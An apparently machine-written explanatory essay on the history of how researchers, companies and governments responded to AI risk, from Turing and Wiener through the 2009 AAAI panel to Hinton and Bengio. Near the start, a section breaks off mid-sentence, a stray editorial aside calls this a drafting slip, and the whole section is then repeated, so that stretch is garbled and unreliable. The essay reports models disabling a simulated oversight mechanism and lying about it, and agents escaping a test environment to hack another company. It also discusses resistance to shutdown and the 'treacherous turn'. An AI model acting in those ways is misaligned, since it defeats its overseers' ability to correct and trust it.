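# How universities, companies and governments have responded to AI risk, and what the history teaches

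## What is the worry about machine intelligence, and who has had to respond to it?

AI risk is the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) causes catastrophic harm, either because people lose control of it or misuse it. A few mathematicians and computer scientists worried about loss of control in the 1950s and 1960s, decades before anyone could build a machine that might escape human control. Most of their colleagues paid little attention. Today researchers study AI risk as its own field, governments have institutes devoted to it, and AI companies mention it in documents they write for investors.

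In its simplest form, the worry is that engineers could build a system that is better than people at planning, persuading, programming and most other things, but whose goal differs somewhat from what people want. People would then try to correct it or switch it off, and the system, being the better planner, might be able to stop them.

People can meet a target in ways that defeat its purpose. If a ministry judges a head teacher by the school's average exam mark, the head can raise the mark by improving the teaching, or by encouraging the weakest pupils to stay at home on the day. Engineers who train AI systems have the same problem, because they reward a system for scoring well on a measure that only stands in for what they want. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment that over 100 experts helped to prepare, calls this goal misspecification.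 It describes an experiment in which human feedback made AI systems better at convincing people that their answers were correct, but no better at giving correct answers. A system can also learn the wrong goal from a sound target. Researchers trained a game-playing agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its designers or users intend. The term does not specify whose intentions count. Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone (2023), in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, call a system aligned if it follows the values of a particular entity, which may be a person, an institution or humanity as a whole. A system aligned with a criminal could therefore still be dangerous to other people.

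Three more terms recur. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good put forward the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which machines able to design better machines would improve very fast. People might then have little time to notice and correct a mistake. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

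Why would a machine resist correction at all? Bostrom's best-known illustration is a superintelligent system with the job of making as many paperclips as possible. Nobody gave it a wish to survive, but it will make fewer paperclips if somebody turns it off, so it has a reason to prevent that, and a reason to gather resources as well. Nor does a shut-down button settle the matter. Burden and her colleagues would be the wrong name for a team led by John Burden, 

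That last sentence is a drafting slip, so here is a clean version of the whole section to replace the text above.

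## What is the worry about machine intelligence, and who has had to respond to it?

AI risk is the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) causes catastrophic harm, either because people lose control of it or because they misuse it. A few mathematicians and computer scientists worried about loss of control in the 1950s and 1960s, decades before anyone could build a machine that might escape human control. Most of their colleagues paid little attention. Today AI risk is a research field, some governments have institutes devoted to it, and AI companies discuss it in the documents they write for investors.

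In its simplest form, the worry is that engineers could build a system that is better than people at planning, persuading, programming and most other things, but that pursues a goal somewhat different from what people want. People would then try to correct it or switch it off, and the system might be able to stop them because it plans better than they do.

People can meet a target in ways that defeat its purpose. If a ministry judges a head teacher by the school's average exam mark, the head can raise the mark by improving the teaching, or by encouraging the weakest pupils to stay at home on exam day. Engineers who train AI systems have the same problem, because they reward a system for scoring well on a measure that is only a proxy for what they want. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment that over 100 experts helped to prepare, calls this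 goal misspecification. It describes an experiment in which human feedback made AI systems better at convincing people that their answers were correct, but no better at answering correctly. A system can also learn the wrong goal during training. Researchers trained a game-playing agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

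Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its designers or users intend. The word leaves open whose intentions count. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone, 2023) defines an aligned system as one that follows the values of a particular entity, which may be a person, an institution or humanity as a whole. Even a perfectly aligned system could therefore harm other people if it is aligned with a criminal.

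The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good put forward the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which machines able to design better machines would improve very fast. If that happened, people might have little time to notice and correct a mistake. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

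A machine could have a reason to resist correction even if nobody gave it a wish to survive. Bostrom's best-known illustration is a superintelligent system whose job is to make as many paperclips as possible. It will make fewer if somebody turns it off, so it has a reason to prevent that and to gather resources. Adding a shut-down button does not solve the problem. Burden and colleagues summarise a result by Soares and others about how much value a system should attach to letting people press the button. If the value is too low, the system resists. If it is too high, the system has a reason to provoke people into pressing it. If engineers balance the value so that the system is indifferent, it has a reason to take large gambles and force a shut-down whenever they do not turn out well.

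The argument assumes that a superintelligent system would choose whatever action scores highest against a fixed goal. Burden and colleagues point out that humans, the most generally intelligent species known, do not obviously behave like that. The computer scientist Yann LeCun argues that machines will have no drive to preserve themselves unless somebody programs one in. Laboratory results give LeCun's critics limited support. When experimenters told models to reach a goal "at all costs", some disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about having done so, though the instruction had partly encouraged such behaviour.

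Bengio and colleagues report that some experts consider human extinction a plausible outcome, while others expect that AI systems will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Using evidence from before December 2025, they judged that the systems of that time could not cause a loss of control, and that AI agents (systems that act with little supervision) could reliably finish some programming jobs of about half an hour. As of December 2026, the strongest models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. In July 2026 the AI company OpenAI disclosed that agents it was testing had got out of a closed test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face, and that its staff had realised this only afterwards. The engineers who run such systems and the officials who oversee the companies now face the practical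 question of whether people can correct them.

### Loss of control, misuse and present harms

Loss of control means that AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, and that regaining it is impossible or extremely costly. According to Bengio and colleagues, for this to happen a system would need sufficient abilities, a tendency to use them against human control, and a setting that gives it the opportunity. Ordinary regulators are most familiar with the last condition. A model has many more ways to do damage when it has access to cloud computing and permission to run code or move money than when it is used as a customer-service chatbot.

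Misuse occurs when an AI system does what a person asks and that person intends harm. Aligning the system more closely with its user does not prevent this and may make it worse. Criminals already use AI to commit fraud and break into computers. In 2025 several developers released new models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out through testing that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons.

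Many harms come from AI systems already in use, such as biased decisions about loans or jobs, surveillance, and falsehoods stated with confidence. The field of AI ethics centres on these harms, while AI safety is concerned mainly with advanced and future systems. Researchers in the two fields have argued over which deserves attention first. Which harms an assessment of AI risk covers is partly an editorial choice. The 2025 edition of Bengio's assessment covered bias, privacy and copyright, but the 2026 edition left them out to concentrate on risks from the most advanced AI capabilities.

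The kind of evidence also differs. Investigators can count victims of fraud, but for loss of control they have laboratory studies, models and theory. Anyone who wants to wait for a documented catastrophe before acting can truthfully say that there has not been one.

### AI winters

By the time people warned that machines could become too capable, AI researchers had a long record of promising capable machines and failing to deliver them. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, told an audience that the world already had machines "that think, that learn, and that create". Luke Muehlhauser collected such statements for Coefficient Giving's *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* and took them as signs of widespread over-optimism. In 1960 Simon went further, predicting that within much less than 25 years machines would be technically able to replace people in every job in an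 organisation.

An AI winter is a period when funding and interest shrink after promises like these fail. The historian Thomas Haigh, in Communications of the ACM's *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, explains why AI was so vulnerable to them. A handful of laboratories did most of the early work. They needed very expensive computers and for decades produced little that anyone could sell, so they depended on persuading a few rich sponsors that spectacular success was close. In the 1960s ARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, reportedly spent more on AI than the rest of the world combined. After a scientific panel criticised machine translation in 1966, American funding for it largely disappeared.

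Popular histories usually count two AI winters, one from about 1974 and another from the late 1980s. Haigh doubts the first. Membership of the main American interest group for AI rose from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 by mid-1978, when that winter should have been at its worst. Haigh suspects that the cuts fell mostly on a few elite laboratories, whose members later wrote the memoirs of the period.

The second winter is much harder to doubt. It followed a boom in expert systems, programs that stored specialists' knowledge as a set of rules. The computer maker DEC boasted that two of them saved it more than $40 million a year. Governments joined the boom too, the American government partly out of fear of Japan. But companies that bought software to replace experts had to hire new experts to maintain it, as Haigh recounts in *How the AI Boom Went Bust* in Communications of the ACM. By 1989 DEC had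 59 technical staff maintaining its expert systems. The slump lasted about two decades.

*The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) records a 1984 conference at which the computer scientist Drew McDermott described a worst case for the field: driverless vehicles fail, start-ups collapse, sponsors leave and everybody renames their projects. Every item on his list was a way for AI to fail. Mitchell Waldrop, a journalist at *Science*, urged the audience to "get out in front of this Frankenstein issue", and remarked that people expect physicists to care about arms control. But he had in mind lost jobs, surveillance and rigid bureaucracy, and did not mention machines beyond control. Roger Schank of Yale, who spoke next, thought public opinion hardly mattered. He thought the opinion of big business did, because the officials who controlled the money listened to its leaders.

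Researchers remained cautious after the boom ended. Grosz (2005), in *Whither AI*, recalled that in 1993–95 they still feared an AI winter and wanted a programme that made realistic promises. Nilsson (1995), in *Eye on the Prize*, described a long shift from programs with general, humanlike abilities to specialised ones, although he expected the older ambition to return. Researchers who had learned not to predict humanlike machines had an obvious reason not to warn about them, since the warning assumes the prediction. It is hard to establish how much this silenced anyone. The caution was also reasonable at the time, given how badly the confident forecasts had done.

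### What each institution can do, and what it stands to lose

Universities can train researchers, test claims in public and make a subject respectable, but they cannot stop a company from releasing a product. Academics who study an unpopular danger mostly risk their reputations. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, Naomi Saphra, an AI researcher at Harvard, said her colleagues used to be suspicious of alignment research, as you would be of someone "trying to recruit you to their religion". She now calls safety research a "super, super hot topic" in computer science departments.

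There may also have been a less creditable motive. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, suggests in his memoir, *Diary of a Doomer*, that the pioneers of deep learning (the method behind today's AI) played down the danger because their approach had long been the underdog and was finally starting to work. This is an opponent's guess about other people's motives, and Krueger also reports that most researchers thought humanlike AI was too far off, which would explain the same behaviour.

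Companies have the most direct power, especially frontier developers, which train the most capable models of their time. They decide what to build, how long to test it and when to release it, and they hold most of the information an outsider would need to judge the risk. A company that admits a danger may lose sales, invite regulation or let a rival get ahead. Bengio and colleagues note that developers have incentives to keep important information to themselves, and that the pace of competition can push them to put speed before safety.

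Companies can also profit from admitting that their products are dangerous. Some critics regard talk of extinction as advertising, because it implies that the product is powerful. Krueger replies that AI safety research is older than the companies now accused of inventing the fear. That is true, and it shows that they did not invent the fear, but they may still profit from it.

Only governments can require tests by law, ban products and negotiate with other states. But they also want the growth and military advantage that AI may bring, and they paid for much of the early research. A member of Canada's AI strategy task force wrote in the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *When Did Common Sense AI Policy Become Radical?* (2026) that four of its thirty members focused on safety and the rest were there to talk about growth. Even a government that is willing to act faces what Bengio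 and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". If it acts early, it may entrench rules that don't work, and if it waits for proof, the harm may come first.

### Dismissal, polite tolerance and institutionalisation

Dismissal means treating the question as needing no answer. In the spring of 2023, a reporter at the White House asked whether it was crazy to worry that AI might kill everyone on Earth, and the press secretary could not suppress her laughter (Krueger, 2023, *Facing AI extinction*). LeCun is not dismissive in this sense, because he has taken the question seriously and gives reasons for answering no.

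Polite tolerance is harder to spot because it looks like acceptance. Krueger remembers telling strangers at conferences, around 2016, that he worked on stopping AI from taking over the world and killing everyone. They would say "That's cool" and name their own speciality. They didn't mock him, as people had a few years earlier, but they didn't change what they were doing either. These are one campaigner's recollections of one part of computer science, but the same thing happens when a minister welcomes a report and then shelves it, or when a company sponsors a safety workshop and keeps to its release schedule.

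Institutionalisation begins when organisations commit budgets, jobs and rules to a concern, so that the work continues after the people who first pressed for it have left. This can happen quickly. In November 2023, about seven months after the laughter in Washington, governments met at Bletchley Park in England for a summit on AI safety and commissioned the assessment that Bengio chairs. But institutionalisation doesn't guarantee influence, because a safety team may have a budget, staff and a written policy and still have no power to delay a launch.

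## Who gave the early warnings, and why did AI researchers set them aside?

In 1950 the British mathematician Alan Turing published the paper that made machine intelligence a scientific question. One objection he discussed, which he called "Heads in the Sand", was that the consequences of machines thinking would be too dreadful, so we should hope that they cannot. He did not think this needed refuting. In a talk about a year later, he argued that machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another, so at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control". He expected intellectuals to oppose thinking machines for fear of losing their jobs, and he proposed no safeguard.

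### Wiener's bottle factory and Samuel's reply

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), gave the worry a more technical form. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he attacked the belief that machines can produce only what people have put into them, and that people can therefore always step in and correct them. His counterexample was an IBM checkers program that learned from its own games and, after 10 to 20 hours of play, could beat the man who had programmed it. Wiener accepted that people might eventually understand how such a machine chose its moves, but he doubted that they would understand in time to correct it, just as a driver who knows exactly how brakes work may still react too slowly to avoid a crash.

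He then asked what happens when a fast machine has slightly wrong instructions. If an owner programs a bottle factory for maximum output, unsold bottles may bankrupt him before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. A machine that learned strategy from war games could win on points but destroy the country it was defending if the scoring did not match what the country wanted. Wiener concluded that people who cannot interrupt a machine must take great care to give it the goal they actually want and not "a colorful imitation of it". Engineers now call this problem goal misspecification.

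Arthur Samuel of IBM, the programmer who kept losing at checkers, answered Wiener in the journal *Science* that September. "A machine is not a genie, it does not work by magic", he wrote, in a passage reproduced in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*. He argued that any intentions a machine seems to have are the programmer's, or "subsidiary intentions" that follow from them by rules the programmer laid down.

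Samuel's argument is a good answer to somebody who fears that a computer will develop a will of its own, but Wiener's bottle factory is dangerous because it carries out bad instructions. Later writers also found the danger in Samuel's "subsidiary intentions", since the paperclip machine's reason to avoid being switched off follows from its job, even if nobody programs it in.

*Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck, 1964), an article in *Fortune*, reported a second argument from Samuel. He argued that people must understand intelligence better than a machine does to teach it to be intelligent, so they will remain superior to it. Samuel allowed one exception, a machine as complex as the brain that acted independently of its makers. He thought that anybody building one was about as likely as every American having a heart attack on the same night. His argument assumes that engineers must understand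 what they build. But developers today only partly understand the inner workings of the systems they train, and Samuel's own program had already found ways to win that he had not thought of.

Samuel never changed his mind. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) called AI "neither a myth nor a threat to man". In draft comments on an older paper by Wiener, Samuel (1981) complained of an "almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation". He thought events had shown the fears to be largely unjustified, which was correct for the computers of 1981.

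### Good, Weizenbaum and Vinge

I. J. Good had worked with Turing as a codebreaker during the Second World War. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. He argued that because designing machines is one of those activities, the first such machine could design better ones and would set off an intelligence explosion. The argument has a gap, because the process could slow down if each improvement is harder to find than the one before.

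Writers usually quote Good's conclusion that such a machine is the last invention people need ever make. Barrat writes in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* that they often leave out his condition, that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good still favoured building it. He opened his paper by asserting that human survival depended on building one early, and Barrat thinks he had the arms race, war and pollution in mind. In autobiographical notes from 1998, Good wrote that he now suspected "survival" should read "extinction".

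Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, worried more that people would give control to machines than that machines would take it. In the 1960s he wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist largely by turning the user's statements into questions, and he was alarmed when people confided in it. In his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason* he argued that people should not give computers certain jobs, such as a judge's, even if computers became able to do them. John McCarthy, who had named the field of AI, published a hostile review titled "An Unreasonable Book".

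Burck described a similar, earlier warning in *Science* by David Johnson and Arthur Kobler. They feared that the computer's neat, unhesitating answers would tempt people to stop making their own judgements, and that military computers might react too fast for anyone to overrule them. Burck thought the warning one-sided, though he conceded that only fools would ignore it, and he took the fact that someone had given it as evidence that people would heed it. He also expected competition to protect against the danger, because a company that left its judgement to a machine would lose to smarter rivals. But once the machine's judgement is better than the rivals', the company that leaves the most to it has the advantage.

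Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, estimated when Good's intelligence explosion would happen. At a NASA symposium in 1993 he predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years and that shortly afterwards "the human era will be ended". He called this event the singularity. He doubted that anyone could keep such a machine confined, and he did not expect governments to prevent the singularity even if they feared it, because the advantage of having such a machine would be too great.

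These warnings had little effect on institutions. In 1970 Good proposed an association to discuss what machine superintelligence would mean for society, but nothing came of it. Wiener's article appeared in one of the most widely read scientific journals, but its most prominent result was Samuel's rebuttal. Weizenbaum had many readers, but most were already uneasy about computers. Until 2000, no organisation seems to have worked mainly on the problem these men had described.

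### Forecasts that failed

By the time Vinge spoke, predictions of thinking machines had a poor record. Herbert Simon forecast in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, and he stood by the forecast when Burck asked him in 1964. No computer beat a reigning champion in a match until 1997. Marvin Minsky of MIT wrote in 1967 that people would substantially solve the problem of creating AI within a generation.

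Good gave the clearest warning but was also one of the worst forecasters. Muehlhauser (2016) traced Good's predicted dates through successive papers. In 1962 Good guessed that the intelligence explosion would come in 1978. By 1970 he expected an ultraintelligent machine in about 1994, give or take ten years. A reader who judged the warning by these forecasts would have dismissed it long before 2009.

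Some of the most notorious forecasts were less foolish than their reputation suggests. Simon predicted that machines would be able to do any work a man can do, but he also discussed the jobs in which people would keep a comparative advantage, from rough manual work to face-to-face service. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, and one with incalculable powers soon afterwards. Minsky denied saying this. Muehlhauser distrusts the quotation with good reason, since the reporter also misspelled the name of the robot he was writing about and called Turing "Ronald".

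Not everyone in the field shared the optimism. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence, 27% expected computers with adult human intelligence within 20 years, while 42% thought it would take more than 50. After about 1973 even the optimists became quiet. Muehlhauser's collection contains only three published individual forecasts of human-level AI from 1971 to 1992, two by the roboticist Hans Moravec and one by David Waltz, who later sat on AAAI's 2009 panel. The collection is probably not representative, because its compilers worked for an organisation with a strong interest in the subject.

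### The Singularity Institute and Bostrom

That organisation was the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Muehlhauser had run it for several years before he wrote his study. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer from the internet forums where futurists discussed the singularity, founded it in 2000 with donations from Brian and Sabine Atkins. He originally meant it to speed up the arrival of AI, but he came to think that a superintelligent system might be dangerous, and from 2005 the institute concentrated on that risk.

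In a chapter for a 2008 book on global catastrophes, Yudkowsky warned against imagining an AI system as a kind of person. He argued that it could kill people without hating them if it had a use for the matter they were made of and a goal that gave their lives no weight. He also argued that researchers would have to work out how to give a system the right goals before anyone built a very capable one, since they might not get a second attempt.

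Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, put the argument in a form that academics could criticize. His paperclip example dates from 2003. In a 2012 paper he separated two claims that earlier writers had not distinguished. The first is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so a very clever machine need not be wise or kind. The second is that machines with very different goals would have similar reasons to preserve themselves and acquire resources. Together the claims explain how a machine without a will of its own could still resist its makers, which Samuel's reply to Wiener had missed. Neither claim shows how likely such a machine is or how soon anyone could build one.

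The institute looked like an unlikely place for computer scientists to seek advice. It ran an annual Singularity Summit, at first with help from Stanford University and the investor Peter Thiel. A newspaper called the first summit a coming-out party for transhumanism, the movement to enhance humans with technology. In 2011 the institute's offices were four apartments in Berkeley.

### The AAAI panel of 2008–09

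In 2008 Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research was president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a leading scientific society for AI researchers. He commissioned a Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures and chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. The panel was to respond to concerns about losing control of computers, and its terms of reference cited Good and Vinge. No comparable group of AI researchers had been asked to do this before, and the panel is the best evidence of what the field's leaders thought.

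AAAI lists 25 panel members, including the two chairs. They included Andrew Ng, Tom Mitchell, Barbara Grosz, the British cognitive scientist Margaret Boden, and Sebastian Thrun, who later developed Google's driverless car. Vinge, Yudkowsky and Bostrom were not members. After several months of emails and phone calls, most of the panel met on 21–22 February 2009 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast.

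The panel worked in three subgroups. David McAllester chaired the one on the pace of AI, public concerns and control. Milind Tambe's subgroup covered nearer-term problems, such as privacy and the handover of tasks between people and machines. Waltz's subgroup, on ethics and law, discussed who should pay when an autonomous system makes a costly mistake, and how machines that appear to care about people would affect those who live with them.

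That August the chairs, Horvitz and Selman (2009), reported in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* that panelists were enthusiastic about what AI would do for medicine, transport and science. They also reported "overall skepticism about the prospect of an intelligence explosion", which Good and Vinge had raised, and similar skepticism about a large-scale loss of control. McAllester's subgroup suggested telling people outside the field about "the low likelihood of the radical outcomes" and explaining why scientists felt comfortable. It also wanted to turn public attention towards shorter-term problems.

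Even so, panel members broadly agreed that researchers should find better ways to understand and verify what complex systems might do, to reduce unexpected outcomes. Some wanted a better definition of an intelligence explosion, and technical work on how likely the different versions were and what each would lead to.

Asilomar was also where molecular biologists had met in 1975 to decide how to handle recombinant DNA. Horvitz and Selman welcomed the association with scientists taking responsibility, but they pointed out that the biologists had met during a moratorium on part of their own research, after a sudden advance. AI, by contrast, had made "relatively graceful, ongoing progress", and its practitioners found the pace disappointing. Some panelists thought that any urgency came from non-experts.

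McAllester chaired the subgroup that had advised reassurance, but he was not reassured himself. When a member of the public wrote to ask whether anyone had yet explained the scientists' reasons, he replied that many people had supported the wording, but that he thought "an AI chain reaction in the next few decades should not be dismissed". He added, "I am trying my very hardest to make it happen." Horvitz was also less certain than the report suggests. He said the idea that a virtual receptionist might lead to something that takes over the world was like a kite evolving into a 747, but when a reporter asked whether he found the singularity ridiculous, he said no, and that he had mixed feelings.

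No final report seems to have appeared. Horvitz and Selman called their report interim and wrote that a final one was still to come. A 2012 book reprinted the text with that sentence intact, and in 2026 AAAI's web page for the panel still linked only to the chairs' report. The panel's members did brief colleagues for an hour at a conference in Pasadena in July 2009, according to IJCAI's *AAAI Study on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009). AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists a *New York Times* article headlined "Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man", which was probably not the kind of press coverage the members had hoped for.

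The panel led to one lasting institution, though it took five years. In *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, Horvitz (2014) explained that the discussions had convinced him a permanent programme was needed, which Stanford agreed to host. Loss of control was one of the programme's 18 suggested topics.

Meanwhile, the argument had reached the field's main conferences. Bryson (2013), in *IJCAI 2013 Panel*, described a 90-minute session called "What If We Succeed?", with Thrun among the speakers. Part of the session was about whether humanity ever faces existential threats. One optimist objected that past catastrophes had destroyed only some group of people, not everyone.

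### Testing four explanations

Discredited forecasts, warnings from outsiders, the lack of any visible danger and professional interest could each explain why researchers set the concern aside.

The failed forecasts explain much of the mood in 2009. Horvitz and Selman themselves pointed to the disappointing pace of progress. Itamar Arel, an AI researcher who commented on the report for the 2012 book, thought it reflected "the disappointment and frustration from the lack of a much-anticipated AI breakthrough". But disappointment can't explain why Samuel dismissed Wiener in 1960, when optimism was near its peak. The people who then expected thinking machines within a generation wrote little about how to control them. A failed forecast is also evidence only about when a machine will arrive, not about whether people will be able to control it.

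Selman, in *Intelligence Explosion*, later recalled that the warnings had come from outside AI and had seemed alarmist, though many researchers stopped feeling this way within five years. This again fits 2009 better than 1960, because Turing and Wiener were founders of the subject and IBM had trusted Good to evaluate one of the first learning machines. AI researchers also hardly responded to an outsider with the opposite message, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who argued in 1965 that the field's methods would not produce general intelligence. Muehlhauser judges that Dreyfus was largely right. In 2009, distrust of outsiders probably affected which version of the argument researchers considered. Horvitz and Selman named the futurist Ray Kurzweil when they described the hopeful view, but named nobody for the fearful one and referred instead to popular novels and films.

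The sceptics' best reason for dismissing the warnings was that nobody in 2009 could point to a dangerous machine. Alon Halevy, a computer scientist at the University of Washington and an editor of one of the field's journals, said he was not worried about whether AI would be friendly. He argued that making a system reasonably intelligent was so hard that making it friendly would be relatively easy. He was right about the difficulty of making the programs he knew intelligent, but that doesn't show friendliness would be easier, since a problem that is hard to reach can also be hard to solve.

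The panel did not always wait for visible danger. Tambe's subgroup considered criminals or hostile governments using AI to build malicious software that could study its victims and act in secret. As far as the panelists knew, nobody had done this, but they still recommended research on defences "in advance of evidence of such criminal efforts". Treating this danger differently from an intelligence explosion is defensible, because computer viruses already existed and a cleverer one was easy to imagine, whereas an intelligence explosion had no weaker version that anyone could inspect. But that would mean the panel required a believable mechanism, which Yudkowsky and others had been trying to supply.

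Professional interest is the hardest of the four reasons to test, since nobody writes it down. Samuel worked for IBM, whose head had predicted that a demonstration of the checkers program would raise the share price by 15 points. It did, according to the Centre for Computing History's *Arthur Lee Samuel*. In 2014, Horvitz wanted researchers to ask whether anxiety about loss of control could slow or shut down important work, and he expected the harm from delaying useful AI to keep outweighing the concerns that some people had voiced. Researchers who worry that their work could be slowed or stopped have a motive to reassure the public.

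The panel's members could have been sceptical without any self-interest, and nothing in the documents shows that self-interest changed anyone's technical judgement. It could also have led them to make bold promises, since researchers had raised money for decades by promising extraordinary machines, and a panel that cared only about funding could have done so again. Self-interest explains the advice about outreach better than it explains the scepticism, because failed forecasts and weak programs were reason enough to be sceptical.

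### What was reasonable in 2009

On the evidence available, the panelists were right not to expect superhuman machines soon. Computers were still poor at recognising what was in a picture. Every warning whose predicted date had passed had been wrong, and the people giving warnings could not point to an experiment in which a machine had resisted correction. The panel's call for research into verifying the behaviour of complex systems was sound, and such research would have been useful whether or not Good was right.

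The panel moved unreasonably from saying an intelligence explosion would not happen soon to saying it was unlikely, and then recommended telling the public so. Some panelists thought the field had yet to define an intelligence explosion properly, so it is hard to see how the panel could have known its probability. The chairs reported that scientists felt comfortable, but gave no technical argument for that comfort. They described the general opinion as sceptical and mentioned no dissent on the main question, even though McAllester disagreed. They recommended research without saying who should do it or pay for it.

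The panelists may also have had a specific reason to doubt that the slow progress that reassured them would continue. Grosz (2015), in *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, listed among the panel's findings that technical surprises might produce a jump in capabilities, and gave deep learning as an example. Hindsight may have influenced that recollection, because deep learning had taken off by 2015 and Horvitz and Selman had not mentioned it in 2009.

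## What changed researchers' minds after 2014, and how far has opinion moved?

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out in the summer of 2014 and became a bestseller. It collected the arguments from his papers and added one about testing. Bostrom argued that a system with the wrong goal has a reason to behave well only while its makers can still correct it. He called the change in behaviour once they can't the "treacherous turn". If he is right, good behaviour in a laboratory is weak evidence of how a stronger system will behave.

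People outside AI took up the subject quickly. In April 2014 the physicist Stephen Hawking argued in a newspaper article, written with the computer scientist Stuart Russell and two others, that the long-term question was whether anyone could control AI at all. Bill Gates endorsed Bostrom's book, and in October Elon Musk said that with AI "we are summoning the demon". AI researchers were less impressed. David Krueger, who was then entering the field, recalls colleagues dismissing the book as "philosophy".

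Russell co-wrote the standard AI textbook and had been speaking about the danger since 2013. But Krueger remembers that people working on deep learning dismissed him too, as a relic of "good old-fashioned AI", the approach that came before machine learning.

In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni asked fellows of AAAI, the society behind the 2009 panel, when they expected superintelligence. Of the 80 who replied, a quarter said never and about two thirds said in more than 25 years. Etzioni concluded that experts did not consider superintelligence a threat. Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe objected that he had asked when it would arrive, not whether it would be dangerous. The 2009 panel had also conflated these two questions.

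Andrew Ng, a member of that panel, gave the best-known version of the opposing view in 2015, when he compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. His argument that it was too early to worry had some force, because nobody could then experiment on a superhuman system and most safety engineering needs something to test. Russell later answered that a better comparison was a plan to move everyone to Mars without thinking about what they would breathe. Companies were already spending heavily to build such systems, and nobody knew how long the safety work would take.

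### Machines begin to see and hear

Bart Selman, who had co-chaired the 2009 panel, gave a different explanation for the change of mood. In slides from about five years after the panel, he said the main reason was that machine perception was finally starting to work, after more than 50 years. Researchers had built programs for planning, search and reasoning on the assumption that something else would identify what was in front of the program, but nothing did. Even the driverless car that Sebastian Thrun's team at Stanford built in 2005 drove around "blind", as Selman put it. Once programs could recognise what a camera saw, engineers could connect them to decades of existing techniques, which made those techniques more useful.

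The success of deep learning also suggested that hardware had been the obstacle. The core ideas dated from the mid-1980s, but they had needed several orders of magnitude more data and computing power. Selman admitted that the field had not predicted this and that many researchers had given up on neural networks. His admission is awkward for the panel he chaired, which had taken comfort from slow and steady progress.

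Selman saw no consensus on what to do. He thought researchers might agree to ban autonomous lethal drones but would struggle to restrict the underlying technology, because driverless cars need it too. He preferred to build in safeguards, such as provable limits on a system's behaviour or a separate AI module that monitors the system as it runs.

Krueger met polite indifference at conferences around 2016, which suggests that the new mood did not go very deep. He recalls that by then Yoshua Bengio, a leader in deep learning, no longer thought the worry was nonsense. Bengio considered it valid and worth a few people's time, though less pressing than other problems. Krueger thought then that the subject was going mainstream, but he was disappointed.

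In his 2023 article for *New Scientist*, Krueger wrote that before he joined the field he had assumed researchers must have good reasons for not worrying. After ten years he attributed their lack of worry mainly to culture and history. He thought researchers had stopped asking what would happen if they succeeded, and were often ignorant of the arguments they dismissed. Krueger is a campaigner and was judging from the people he had met, but *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, a 2025 survey of AI experts, gives him some support. It reports that many respondents were highly skilled in machine learning but had little exposure to the core ideas of AI safety.

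### Hinton, Bengio and LeCun

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for their work on deep learning. All three had played down the danger of AI in the mid-2010s, but Hinton and Bengio changed their minds in the spring of 2023.

Hinton left Google that May so that he could speak freely. He had thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, and said he no longer did. He gave two technical reasons. A large language model has perhaps a hundredth as many connections as a human brain, yet it knows far more than any one person, so its way of learning may be better than ours. Digital systems can also share what they learn. Thousands of copies of a model can each study something different and pool the results, whereas people have to teach each other slowly, in words. These are reasons to expect very capable machines,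 but not hostile or disobedient ones. For that part of the worry, Hinton relied on arguments that others had been making for years.

Bengio told a US Senate subcommittee in July 2023 that he and other researchers had thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, but now believed it could come within a few years or decades. Elsewhere that year he put a "twenty percent probability" on a catastrophic outcome, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a treaty proposal.

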